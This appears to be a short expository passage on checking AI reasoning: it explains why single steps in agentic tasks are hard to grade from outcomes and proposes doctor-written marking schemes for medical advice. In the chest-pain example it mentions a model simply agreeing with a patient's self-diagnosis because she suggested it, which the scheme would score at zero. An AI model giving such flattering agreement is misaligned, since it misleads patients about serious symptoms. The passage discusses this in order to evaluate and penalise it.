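A single step is harder to judge when a model is carrying out a task, such as fixing a program or booking a trip. Reading a file before editing it, for example, might be sensible or a waste of time, depending on what is in the file. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that the correctness of one action in such tasks is "not clear-cut", and that researchers estimate it from how the task turns out. Because that estimate depends on the outcome, it can't provide an independent check on how the model got there.

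No rules determine how much evidence medical advice needs, but doctors could write marking schemes for common complaints. For the woman with chest pain, a scheme might give points for asking whether the pain spreads to her arm or jaw and whether she is short of breath, and none for agreeing that she has strained a muscle just because she suggested it. A verifier could apply this scheme without a formal definition of reasoning. But the scheme would cover only the possibilities its writers had thought of, so a patient with an unusual illness, like a mathematician with a new theorem, might have no scheme that fits.
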